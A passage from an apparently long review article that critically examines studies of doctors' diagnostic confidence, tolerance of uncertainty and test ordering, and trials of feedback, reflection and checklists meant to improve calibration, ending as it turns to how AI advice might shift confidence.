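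Tax points are also an imperfect measure of information gathering because they include the doctor's time. In *A dangerously underrated entity*, another study from Bern, patients who arrived with vague complaints used more of the doctors' time than other patients (a median of 485 points against 433) but less laboratory work and imaging. The two groups' totals did not clearly differ, so patients with similar totals may have had different amounts of testing.

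### Whether the doubtful diagnoses were the wrong ones

Hautz and colleagues argue that extra testing is welcome if a doctor's doubt is a sign of likely error, and wasteful if it only reflects a lack of experience with such cases. An earlier paper on the same group of patients, *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2019), tested whether doubt was a sign of error. It compared 755 patients' diagnoses on leaving the emergency department with their diagnoses on leaving hospital. Experienced internists judged each pair without knowing how long the patient had stayed or whether the patient had died.

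The diagnosis changed substantially in 93 patients (12.3%). In 68 of them, the emergency diagnosis did not appear on the discharge list. These 93 patients stayed in hospital longer than the others (10.3 days against 6.9) and died more often (8.6% against 3.8%), although they had seemed no sicker on arrival.

Doctors' confidence did not clearly predict which diagnoses would change. Higher confidence was associated with lower odds of a change, but the odds ratio was 0.80 with an interval from 0.57 to 1.12, so low confidence may be a useful warning sign or no warning at all. The only rating that predicted a change was how typical the doctor thought the patient's presentation was of the diagnosis. When the doctor thought it atypical, the odds of a change were about twice as high, or three times as high in the fullest model.

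Calling a presentation atypical is arguably a way of expressing doubt, and a more specific one than a general confidence rating. Because the model included both, the typicality rating may have accounted for some of the association that would otherwise have been attributed to confidence. Even so, adding the typicality rating to a model that used only the patient's age, sex and urgency improved prediction only slightly, raising the area under the curve from 0.52 to 0.58. The researchers had no questionnaire for 250 of the 755 patients and estimated the missing ratings statistically.

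In *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* (2022), Birrenbach, Hoffmann and colleagues used another possible sign of doubt, the label that the doctor chose. Of 686 patients from the same period, 100 left the emergency department with a vague diagnosis such as "fever of unknown origin". These patients used about as many diagnostic resources as the rest, and their diagnoses changed about as often (13.0% against 12.5%). If vague labels reflect doubt, that doubt did not lead doctors to search more. But a doctor may also choose a vague label after a thorough search that found nothing.

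### Busy shifts and informal second opinions

The workload ratings in Bern had no visible relation to spending, but a busy doctor may think differently even when spending the same amount. In a pilot study at one hospital, 47 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in caring for inpatients, agreed to have their shifts tracked. The researchers had complete data for 37 of them and 160 newly admitted patients. They counted admissions and pager messages, and took the number of possible diagnoses, tests and consultations from the medical record. At the end of the shift, the hospitalists answered questions about their focus and diagnostic confidence.

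Each additional admission roughly doubled the odds that a hospitalist reported difficulty focusing on the present. Busier hospitalists also listed fewer possible diagnoses, according to a summary in ACP Hospitalist (2023), a magazine for hospital doctors. The effect was small, about one fewer diagnosis for every 50 extra pages. The main findings concerned focus and the number of diagnoses listed, not confidence or test orders. End-of-shift ratings are also hard to connect with decisions about individual patients. In the HyGene model, a shorter list would make a doctor surer of the remaining diagnoses, so busy doctors could become more confident without learning anything new. The pilot was too small to test this.

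Clinicians can also gather information by asking a colleague. In *Informal peer diagnostic second opinion* (2026), Miyagami, Auerbach and colleagues surveyed 338 hospital clinicians at 13 hospitals. Of these, 97.3% believed that a second opinion from a peer improved diagnostic accuracy, and 98.2% felt safe discussing uncertainty. Yet only 51.5% said they routinely sought one when they were unsure of a diagnosis. The most common barriers were lack of time (64.3%) and fear of bothering colleagues (56.6%). Less experienced clinicians were more likely to mention feeling vulnerable (39.2% against 26.8%).

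So about half of these clinicians reported that they did not routinely seek a second opinion when in doubt, even though they valued second opinions. The vignette experiments would have missed this because requesting a second opinion in them took nobody's time. The survey, however, relied on clinicians' own reports, and people who value second opinions may overstate how often they seek them.

### Surer after the scan

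Imaging studies are among the few that record doctors' confidence both before and after a test. Pandharipande, a radiologist at Harvard, and colleagues surveyed 245 emergency physicians at four centres about 1,280 patients whom they had sent for a CT scan. The physicians gave their leading diagnosis and their confidence in it, from 0% to 100%, before the scan and again once they had the result.

| Complaint | Leading diagnosis changed | Median rise in confidence | Decision on admission changed |
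|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 51% | 25 points | 25% |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 42% | 20 points | 19% |
| Headache | 24% | 13 points | 19% |

Median confidence after the CT scan was 95% for all three complaints. Physicians who were more confident before the scan were less likely to change their diagnosis, so Pandharipande called them good judges of their own certainty in the news report *Study: CT Can Change ER Physicians' Diagnoses*. According to the same report, physicians who were more than 90% sure still changed their diagnosis in 4% to 21% of cases. If the scan was always right, well-calibrated physicians would have changed fewer than 10% of these diagnoses, so the top of that range suggests overconfidence.

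An earlier study of 584 emergency patients with abdominal complaints allows a rougher version of the same check. Physicians' average certainty rose from 70.5% before the scan to 92.2% after it, and the leading diagnosis changed in 49% of patients. If the diagnosis after the scan was always right, the initial diagnosis was right about 51% of the time, and physicians had been overconfident by about 20 points. The overconfidence was smaller if some of those changes only made a correct diagnosis more precise, which is possible.

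These calculations assume that the second diagnosis was correct, which the ratings alone can't establish. Suppose that doctors are 70% sure of their diagnoses in 100 patients and get 70 of them right. After a scan they are 92% sure. If they now get 92 right, the scan has improved their accuracy as much as their confidence. If they get only 75 right, it has improved their accuracy slightly and made them overconfident by 17 points. A survey of confidence before and after the scan would give the same results in both cases. Oskamp's judges resembled the second case, since their confidence rose by 20 points and their accuracy by 2.

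CT is much better evidence about an abdomen than a life history is about a person's behaviour, so much of the rise in doctors' confidence was probably justified. Changes in management are still a better sign of a scan's value than confidence, and they were less common than changes in diagnosis for all three complaints. Doctors also don't always equate gaining confidence from a test with using it to make decisions. *Role of diagnostic testing in reducing unnecessary antibiotic use* reports a survey of 108 respondents in Chinese primary care, in which 63.9% agreed that testing for respiratory infections increased their confidence, but only 55.5% agreed that the results informed their decisions.

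The imaging studies also can't show whether doubt makes doctors order scans, because they included only patients who were scanned. They left out cases in which a doctor felt sure enough to skip the scan.

Medical records do include patients who had no scan, but they contain little good information on how certain doctors were. In the London admission notes that Chen and colleagues reviewed, doctors expressed uncertainty in 80% of the 430 records that listed several diagnoses, compared with 26% of those that listed one. They never described a single diagnosis as "definite" or "confirmed". The researchers could not link the notes to the diagnosis at discharge, so they could not tell whether diagnoses stated without uncertainty were more often right. They suggest adding a certainty rating from 1 to 10 under the working diagnosis on the admission form.

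### Doctors who find uncertainty disconcerting

A doctor's general attitude to uncertainty is easier to study on a large scale than their confidence in each case, because one questionnaire can be matched with years of billing records. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (Begin, Hidrue and colleagues, 2022) did this for 217 primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and their 117,644 patients. The doctors rated how much they agreed with one statement, "I find the uncertainty involved in patient care disconcerting". The 62 who agreed were classed as having low tolerance of uncertainty, and the 96 who disagreed as having high tolerance.

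Doctors with a low tolerance for uncertainty ordered fewer tests, contrary to what one might expect. The table gives the share of patients who had each test and the odds ratio, adjusted for differences between the patients. A ratio below 1 means low-tolerance doctors were less likely to order the test.

| Test | Low tolerance | High tolerance | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
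| Blood count | 25.0% | 34.7% | 0.66 (0.50–0.88) |
| Thyroid | 17.6% | 26.0% | 0.67 (0.52–0.88) |
| Liver function | 25.9% | 33.6% | 0.72 (0.53–0.99) |
| Basic metabolic profile | 33.5% | 41.9% | 0.78 (0.60–1.00) |
| Lipids | 33.2% | 38.9% | 0.91 (0.73–1.14) |
| High-cost imaging | 7.3% | 8.2% | 1.01 (0.86–1.19) |
| Blood count with white-cell types | 10.3% | 11.6% | 1.07 (0.76–1.52) |

Low-tolerance doctors also had younger patients, with 57.8% under 50 and 14.5% aged 70 or over, compared with 46.3% and 19.4% for high-tolerance doctors. The gap remained when the researchers left out children. Older people have more illnesses and more blood tests, so age must explain some of the difference in testing.

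It is unclear how far the adjusted figures account for this. The methods section lists age among the factors adjusted for, but the notes to the results list it for the models of patient experience, outpatient visits and emergency visits, and not for the models of tests. If the researchers did leave age out of the test models, the adjusted ratios are too low, though age probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For example, if doctors ordered blood counts for 20% of patients under 50, 40% of those aged 50–69 and 50% of older ones, the difference in ages would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, whereas the actual gap was 9.7.

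Begin and colleagues suggest that doctors who are uncomfortable with uncertainty may suppress it and settle on a diagnosis too early. That is possible, but the data don't include diagnoses. Most of the tests are routine blood tests, which primary care doctors often use for check-ups and monitoring known diseases, so ordering fewer of them need not mean a shorter search for the cause of a symptom. The groups hardly differed on expensive imaging, where one might expect a nervous doctor to stand out. The researchers also couldn't tell which tests were appropriate.

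Emergency doctors seem to behave differently. Begin and colleagues cite earlier studies from emergency departments in which doctors with a low tolerance of uncertainty tended to order more tests. *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy* (Zwaan and Hautz, 2019) discusses an experiment in which 90 doctors from three English emergency departments read four written cases and rated four acceptable ways of managing each. Two of the four were cautious, with further tests or admission to hospital. More experienced doctors favoured the cautious options less, with a medium to large correlation. According to the Bern researchers, doctors in that experiment who tolerated uncertainty better also chose plans that used fewer resources.

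Lawton and colleagues concluded from their study that tolerance of uncertainty grows with experience. Zwaan and Hautz think instead that emergency work becomes less uncertain as doctors learn which cues matter, so experienced doctors have less uncertainty to tolerate. They add that experienced clinicians can be comfortable with a plan while unsure of the diagnosis, because they have ruled out conditions that need immediate action. This disagreement matters for training, because teaching junior doctors to tolerate doubt would be dangerous if their doubt is justified.

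Differences in setting may explain some of the conflict between the Boston and emergency department findings. An emergency doctor has to decide within hours whether a patient can safely go home, and a scan can help answer that, whereas a primary care doctor can ask the patient to come back next week. But evidence from outside emergency care also points to more testing. Waite and colleagues report that clinicians who tolerate uncertainty poorly order a larger share of low-value tests, and that doctors who order a lot of low-value imaging for back pain also tend to do so for headaches. They interpret the second finding as a sign of discomfort with uncertainty, though a local habit of ordering scans would produce the same pattern.

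Two studies with simulated patients suggest that intolerance of uncertainty has little influence. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, 127 physiotherapists worked through an easy, a medium and a difficult case on a computer. Their intolerance of uncertainty predicted neither whether they asked for examination results nor how confident they were. Higher confidence was associated with better treatment choices in the easy case (r = 0.41) and worse ones in the medium and difficult cases (r = −0.31 and −0.39).

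In the other study, 40 French family doctors questioned a filmed patient, a 69-year-old man whose breathlessness came from a clot in the lung that did not present in the usual way. Lorenzo, Pelaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Additional Investigations and Referrals by Primary Care Physicians in Uncertain Clinical Situations*, found that doctors with less than ten years' experience ordered about two more tests and referrals than more experienced doctors, mostly routine blood tests. These younger doctors were also more anxious and reacted more strongly to uncertainty. But after adjustment for age and other factors, the more anxious doctors ordered slightly fewer tests, by about 1.6% for each point on the anxiety scale. With 40 doctors and one patient, this result depends heavily on how the model separates the effects of youth and anxiety, but it is in the same direction as the Boston result.

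Together with the physiotherapists' ratings, these conflicting results are a good reason not to use the trait as a stand-in for confidence.

### Probabilities that are too high

Doctors may order too many tests, or treat too readily, because they overestimate the probability of disease. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them residents. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease in four everyday scenarios, before a test and after each possible result. The table compares their median answers with the ranges that an expert panel drew from published research.

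| Scenario | Before test: practitioners | Before test: evidence | After positive test: practitioners | After positive test: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

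Morgan and colleagues attribute most of the error to the starting estimates, which is right for pneumonia but not for the exercise test. For pneumonia, updating the practitioners' starting estimate of 80% with the X-ray's true likelihood ratio of 2.6 gives about 91%, close to their answer of 95%. For the exercise test, the true likelihood ratio of 2.0–2.7 should have raised their starting estimate of 10% to only about 18–23%. They answered 70%, so most of the error came from reading too much into the result.

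Respondents made an even larger error on a purely numerical question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. For every true positive there are about 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine", and the survey may partly measure unfamiliarity with the format.

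A doctor who overestimates the chance of disease can be underconfident in the diagnosis. One who puts the chance of breast cancer at 5% is 95% sure that the woman doesn't have it, when 99.7% would be justified. This underconfidence encourages testing. When the estimated chance of disease is high, however, overestimating it makes testing pointless. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia, compared with 99.6% after a positive one, so for most of them the X-ray could not have changed the treatment. According to the evidence, the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray is 10–19%, which could well be low enough to withhold antibiotics.

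Some doctors order tests even when they can work out that the probability of disease is too low to justify them. *Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 65 articles on unnecessary testing. In one, a study of 1,029 emergency physicians, over half tested at probabilities well below the threshold justified by the test's accuracy and the disease's harm. The study attributed this to discomfort with diagnostic uncertainty. If so, these doctors behave as the confidence rule predicts, searching until they feel sure. But the same behaviour would make sense if missing a disease harmed the doctor as well as the patient.

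### Other reasons to order a test

Fear of litigation was the most frequently cited cause in the review by Lam and colleagues (34 articles), ahead of pressure from patients (29) and intolerance of uncertainty (24). The counts reflect how often researchers cited each cause, not how strong it is. In one US survey, 97% of emergency physicians said that fear of being sued or of missing an unlikely diagnosis led them to order advanced scans they thought unnecessary. Other studies in the review found that malpractice was not a major reason for testing.

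In medical records, a test ordered for fear of missing a disease can look like a sign of low confidence. A doctor who is 98% sure that a man with chest pain is not having a heart attack may still order a troponin test, because missing one would be disastrous. The threshold model allows for this. Fear of litigation can lead to the same decision, though in that case the doctor bears the loss. In both situations, raising the doctor's confidence might do little to reduce testing.

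Doctors also order tests for reasons that have little to do with their own doubt. According to Lam and colleagues, doctors were more likely to agree to a test they thought unnecessary if the patient threatened to see someone else. In an Irish study, almost half of the interns requested tests because they believed their consultant would want them. Payment matters too. Australian family doctors, who earn a fee for each service, ordered more prostate tests than British ones, who don't.

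Convenience may explain a good deal of testing in emergency departments. In interviews for *Provider perception of presentations with nonspecific back pain in the emergency department*, one doctor said, "If I can draw on unlimited resources, then I will just do it." Others mentioned that patients were more satisfied after an X-ray and that tests helped to fill the waiting time. In a US children's emergency department, senior doctors were more likely to order imaging for abdominal pain when they saw the child on their own than when they worked with a resident. *Resource Utilization and Throughput in Pediatric Abdominal Pain* suggests lack of time as a possible reason, because ordering a scan can be quicker than reassuring a family.

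In a 2017 US survey that Lam and colleagues cite, 84% of doctors gave reducing uncertainty as a reason for ordering low-value tests, and 78% said they ordered them "just to be safe". These answers overlap, and doctors may find it easier to admit that they want to reduce uncertainty than that they want to avoid a lawsuit or end the visit.

### When the sickest patients get both more doubt and more tests

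Hospital records could show a strong link between doubt and testing even if doubt had no effect on testing. For example, doctors might order ten tests for each of 100 patients with complicated illnesses and four for each of 100 patients with simple ones, however sure they feel. If they are unsure about 70 of the complicated cases and 20 of the simple ones, the 90 patients whose doctors are unsure get 8.7 tests on average, and the other 110 get 5.6. A researcher who saw only confidence and test counts would conclude that doubt adds about three tests per patient.

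Chen and colleagues cite a study in which patients whose doctors were very uncertain about a diagnosis of heart failure stayed in hospital longer, died more often and were more likely to return within a year. Doubt seldom makes a patient sicker, so it is more likely that sicker patients are harder to diagnose. The Bern researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, using triage category, blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level, which helps. But a doctor at the bedside knows far more about a patient's complexity than those four measurements capture, and the effects of whatever they miss will look like effects of doubt.

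The timing of the ratings can bias the result in the opposite direction. Suppose one doctor is unsure, orders a scan and becomes sure, while another with a similar patient is sure from the start and orders nothing. If both rate their confidence afterwards, at admission, as the doctors in Bern did, they will give the same rating. The data would then show no link between doubt and testing, even though doubt caused the scan. The true effect of confidence on testing in Bern could therefore be smaller or larger than the published figure.

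Having doctors rate their confidence before they order anything would remove the timing problem, and comparing patients of the same doctor would remove differences between cautious and confident doctors. Neither step would account for complexity that only the doctor can see. Observational data are better suited to questions that aren't about cause and effect, such as how often confident doctors are wrong with real patients, provided someone checks the final diagnosis independently.

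## Trials of training and checklists that aim to correct confidence

Hospital records can't show whether making a doctor less confident would lead them to gather more information, because doctors are less sure about sicker patients and also order more tests for them. A trial could test this by lowering some doctors' confidence and comparing their requests for information with those of other doctors. Some trials of feedback, structured reflection and checklists come close to this design, but in most of them the participants could not request more information.

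Training can reduce overconfidence with or without changing how much information doctors gather. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure on average, gets 50% of diagnoses right and stops searching once 75% sure. Training that raises accuracy to 80% removes the overconfidence without changing how much the doctor searches. Training that lowers average confidence to 50% also removes it, but the doctor then searches further in most cases, including many in which the first diagnosis was right. A trial that reports only that confidence now matches accuracy doesn't show which of these happened. Of the trials below, only two recorded which tests participants ordered, and one more recorded what doctors prescribed.

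### Telling doctors whether they were right

Doctors seldom learn whether their diagnoses were correct, so the obvious remedy is to tell them. Researchers in Rotterdam have tested this feedback in three trials, using cases with known diagnoses.

Nederhand and colleagues gave 42 specialists and 43 second-year medical students three written cases. About half the participants saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Everyone then diagnosed three new cases without feedback. The researchers scored each person on the average distance between confidence and accuracy, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The feedback group scored 0.18 and the others 0.26 (p = 0.049). Both groups got 79% of the diagnoses right across the six cases, so calibration seems to have improved without a change in accuracy. *Learning to Calibrate* (2019) reports a similar benefit outside medicine, among 122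 psychology students who saw the correct definitions after trying to recall them.

The scoring makes the medical result less convincing. Nederhand and colleagues counted any rating from 4 to 7 as half sure and any rating from 8 to 10 as fully sure. Specialists got 91% of the cases right, so a specialist who rated every case 8 would have scored almost perfectly. Raising one correct case from 7 to 8 improves a person's score by 0.17, twice the difference between the groups. Some participants may simply have learned that the cases were easy and rated the next ones higher.

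The trial in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* used harder cases, including multiple sclerosis and an infection of the spine. The 69 residents in general practice got only 42% right. The half who saw the correct diagnosis after each of the 12 cases were no better calibrated than the other half. The table shows the residents' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 9.

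| Residents' confidence | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| When right | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| When wrong | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Feedback mainly lowered confidence in correct diagnoses, where it was already too low. Confidence in wrong diagnoses fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. Residents who acted on these ratings would have rechecked more of their correct diagnoses and hardly any more of their errors. The researchers suspect that the residents became cautious about everything after seeing their mistakes, though this comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

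The third and largest trial, *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), recruited 125 Dutch medical interns near the start of their clinical training, and 116 finished. Each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options such as a collapsed lung or a tumour. One group got no feedback, another learned only whether each answer was right, and the third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

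| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Right on the new ones | Average confidence | Gap in points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis explained | 68% | 64% | −4 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of feedback reduced the interns' overconfidence by making them better at reading X-rays. Accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, while confidence rose by about 6. An intern who looks for more information until sure enough would therefore have looked for less afterwards, and the gain in accuracy would have justified this.

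Staal and colleagues measured calibration by R², which here compares the interns with one another. As in their earlier experiment with residents, this doesn't measure whether an intern knew which X-rays were doubtful. The rise in R² from 0.05 to 0.19 is also uncertain, because a rough test on the published figures, with about 40 interns in each group, gives a p-value near 0.3.

The gains carried over to new X-rays, but these showed the same five diagnoses in the same format. It is unclear whether the gains lasted, because the test came immediately after the training. On difficult X-rays, R² stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 in every group, and Staal and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback helps mainly with easier cases. But the test contained only two difficult X-rays, which is too few to judge anyone's calibration.

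### Feedback in the clinic

An older series of studies, at US student health services, looked at real patients and focused on strep throat, a bacterial infection that antibiotics can treat. *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) describes a training programme for 11 experienced physicians, with a one-hour lecture, three sessions of computer feedback and monthly reports of how many throat cultures had come back positive. Afterwards, the physicians predicted culture results better in simulated patients. *Controlled Trial Using Computerized Feedback to Improve Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Poses, 1992) tested much the same combination in a trial of 14 experienced physicians. The computer program taught them a rule for predicting the probability of strep throat.

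Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, then checked whether better probability estimates had changed doctors' prescribing. Physicians at the Pennsylvania site, who received the training, had been overestimating the probability of strep throat, and their overestimates fell markedly. Yet they prescribed antibiotics to 100 of 290 patients before the training (34.5%) and to 90 of 225 afterwards (40%). The rise could be due to chance, but the figures make a large fall unlikely. Physicians at the comparison site in Nebraska, who heard a standard lecture, did not change their estimates or their prescribing much.

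The threshold model is one possible explanation. If a physician's treatment threshold is 20% and training lowers the estimate for a patient from 70% to 40%, the patient still gets antibiotics. The other possibility is that the physicians never used the probability to decide. Poses and colleagues found that the link between patients' clinical findings and the decision to treat hardly changed, which suggests that the physicians kept responding to the same signs. Either way, doctors can learn to estimate probabilities more accurately without changing how they treat patients. The study covered only treatment, so it doesn't show whether training changed test ordering, and the researchers planned the analysis only after collecting the data.

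Strep throat suits feedback because a culture gives a fairly clear answer. Feedback is harder for pneumonia because chest imaging and the discharge diagnosis can disagree. Butler, Taft and colleagues (2024), in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, built a tool that shows emergency clinicians how their own pneumonia diagnoses compare with both. Across the department, imaging supported 65% of the emergency diagnoses of pneumonia, but only 26% of the patients given that diagnosis had pneumonia as a discharge diagnosis. A clinician who is usually 65% sure when diagnosing pneumonia would look well calibrated against imaging but 39 points overconfident against the discharge diagnosis.

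Butler and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians, who spoke well of the tool and described their usual feedback as patchy. Some trusted the tool's figures completely, while others doubted that the comparison was valid. Many said their main goal was to treat the patient and decide where the patient should go next, and that the diagnosis was a means to that end. The researchers didn't test whether the tool changed anyone's confidence or requests.

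*Calibrate Dx*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, takes clinicians through a review of their own diagnostic performance. *Evaluation of Calibrate Dx*, a grant record in NIH RePORTER, describes a plan to try the guide with hospitalists at two institutions, using self-assessment and discussion with a colleague, and to look for changes in calibration and behaviour. The project is under way and runs until January 2029. Its first aim is to work out how to measure calibration in everyday hospital practice.

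### Making doctors argue against their first idea

Reflection trials aim to prevent premature closure by having participants look for evidence against their first diagnosis. They name the diagnosis that comes to mind, list the evidence for and against it, do the same for some alternatives, and then choose a diagnosis.

In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 61 final-year Brazilian medical students diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions. They had 30 seconds to give a first answer. Thirty-three then spent three and a half minutes reflecting, with two alternative diagnoses, while the other 28 did a word puzzle. Final accuracy was 49.7% in the reflection group and 38.4% in the puzzle group.

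The true gain in accuracy from reflection is probably modest, because the reflection group was already 5.5 points ahead on first answers, about half of that 11-point difference. After reflecting, the group gained 3.8 points, or roughly half a photograph out of 12, while the puzzle group lost 2.1. The researchers also assigned whole clinical rotations to one activity or the other, so the groups may have differed from the start.

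Confidence averaged 64% after reflection and 59% after the puzzle, while overconfidence was 15 points after reflection and 20 after the puzzle. Both differences could be due to chance. The results change somewhat when the photographs are split by difficulty.

| Photographs | Group | Right | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier | Puzzle | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Six easier | Reflection | 77% | 69% | −8 |
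| Six harder | Puzzle | 17% | 52% | +35 |
| Six harder | Reflection | 23% | 59% | +37 |

On the easier photographs, reflection turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence, entirely because students' answers became more accurate. On the harder ones, students were still 59% sure of their answers after spending minutes listing evidence against them, and 77% of those answers were wrong.

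Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked how much reflection is enough. They gave 186 students four written cases. A control group wrote down a first impression, a short-reflection group had to consider two alternatives, and a long-reflection group had to consider six. Lambe and colleagues worried that students who struggled to think of a sixth alternative might conclude that there were no good ones and become surer of their first idea.

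Reflection did not improve accuracy. The control group got 47% right, the short group 42% and the long group 41%. Of the 70 diagnoses that students changed after reflecting, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Confidence barely changed, moving by about 0.1 points from averages of around 3 in both reflection groups. The long version was a weak test of the backfiring idea, because students in that group came up with only three alternatives on average. Lambe and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy, so the trial does not show whether reflection affected calibration.

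Students who reflected had the right diagnosis on their list in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 42%. When they listed it but chose another, they needed a finding that would distinguish between the candidates, and the written cases gave them no way to ask for one.

### Lists, prompts and a checklist on the ward

In the trial in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin each saw six simulated patients with breathlessness on a computer. They could choose freely from 30 tests before giving a diagnosis. A control group gave only a final diagnosis, while a second group was also prompted to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest had the same prompt plus a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct diagnosis for half the cases, and a warning that it might be missing.

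| Condition | Right | Average confidence | Gap in points | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 59% | +10 | 2:59 |
| Prompt only | 53% | 65% | +12 | 3:28 |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73% | −2 | 3:52 |
| List without it | 43% | 68% | +25 | 4:20 |

The list helped a lot when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, students were 9 points more confident than the control group and slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Students with an incomplete list were therefore the most overconfident, and they also spent the longest on the case. The prompt alone made no clear difference to accuracy or confidence.

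The researchers conclude that the need to include the right diagnosis limits the value of such lists. If the figures hold, though, a list improves overall accuracy as long as it contains the right diagnosis more than about 19% of the time, which a good list for breathlessness should easily do. The harm falls on patients whose disease is missing from the list, because their doctor is then both wrong and more confident. A list that a computer generates for each patient would carry the same risk.

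Neither the list nor the prompt changed how many tests students ordered. The average was between 22 and 24 out of 30 in every condition. Because tests cost nothing, students ordered most of them even without a list, so a list could hardly have made them order many more. The tests also didn't become more relevant, judged by how many experts had chosen each one, but average relevance can't change much when students order most of the tests. The trial is therefore poor evidence that lists don't affect information gathering, although the family doctors who saw lists in the seven-cue experiment didn't request many more cues either.

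Resolution, which the researchers called self-monitoring, did not clearly change. Confidence was 17 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones with the prompt alone, but only 3 points higher with a list that included the right diagnosis. That could be a real drop in resolution, since picking a diagnosis from a list may feel equally convincing whether or not it is right. But each student saw only three cases with such a list.

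Some checklists remind doctors how to think instead of naming diseases. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* describes one called TWED (threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors), which prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis and look for alternatives.

The pilot study of hospitalists' shifts described earlier also included a checklist, one of several measures meant to prevent errors. From September to December 2018 the researchers recorded ordinary shifts. From January to June 2019 the hospitalists could use a quieter workspace with privacy screens, noise-cancelling headphones, breathing exercises, an app that suggests diagnoses, and a checklist for pausing before settling on a diagnosis. They used the checklist in 17 of 44 shifts and the app in three. Some thought the checklist too basic for doctors with their experience.

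The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, from 7.7 to 7.8 out of 10, and neither did the number of diagnoses they listed. Laboratory tests rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per patient, which is the one clear change in information gathering in any of these trials. The intervention may not have caused the increase, because the researchers compared different months with different patients. They also could not tell whether the extra tests prevented any errors.

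### Whether calibration can be taught

The researchers in the dermatology trial doubt that calibration is a separate skill. They argue that judging whether a diagnosis is right takes the same knowledge as making it, so a student who doesn't recognise melanoma can't recognise a mistake about melanoma. They also cite an old review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. On this view, the way to make doctors' confidence more accurate is to teach them more medicine.

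The X-ray trial fits this well, since the interns' calibration improved along with their accuracy. The dermatology trial, where reflection helped only on the easier photographs, also fits, but that split is weaker support than it seems. The researchers sorted the photographs by how many students got them right, which guarantees low accuracy in the harder half. Unless confidence falls just as far, there will be a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

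The argument treats two things a doctor might learn as one. The first is how often they are right overall. A resident who gets 42% of hard cases right could learn that figure from feedback, say "42%" every time, and have no gap between confidence and accuracy, without learning any medicine. The strep throat physicians seem to have learned something similar about their patients. The second is resolution, which means knowing which cases are doubtful. The argument is much stronger for resolution, because none of the Rotterdam feedback trials showed that participants had got better at it, and the residents may have got worse.

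Even resolution doesn't depend entirely on the knowledge needed to get the diagnosis right. Among the pathologists who read biopsies, accuracy was essentially unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Some warning signs also don't depend on knowing the answer. Residents took longer over the cases they got wrong, and in Bern a diagnosis was about twice as likely to change when the doctor had found the presentation atypical. A doctor could learn to treat slowness or a poor fit as a reason to order another test, much as experts slow down when a case becomes difficult. The researchers who tested feedback on the general practice residents suggest similar training, with feedback on the diagnostic process as well as the answer, but say nobody yet knows which signs work for doctors in training.

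## Experiments on how AI advice changes a doctor's confidence

AI can now offer a second opinion on almost any case, which could warn doctors who can't tell which of their own diagnoses are doubtful. The advice can raise a doctor's confidence and end the search for information if it agrees with the diagnosis, or lower confidence and reopen the search if it disagrees.

In the earlier worked example, testing was worthwhile when the probability of disease was between 5.4% and 61.5%. Suppose an AI tool correctly identifies 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 50% should order the test. A positive AI result raises that chance to 80%, so the doctor should treat without testing. A doctor who starts at 70% would treat without testing, but a negative AI result lowers the chance to 37%, which makes the test worthwhile.

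These changes are justified only if the AI adds something to what the doctor already knows. If it relies on the same findings and makes mistakes in the same cases, its agreement is weak evidence. If its answer adds nothing, the doctor who started at 50% should stay there and order the test, because a rise to 80% would be false confidence.

### How far advice moves a diagnosis

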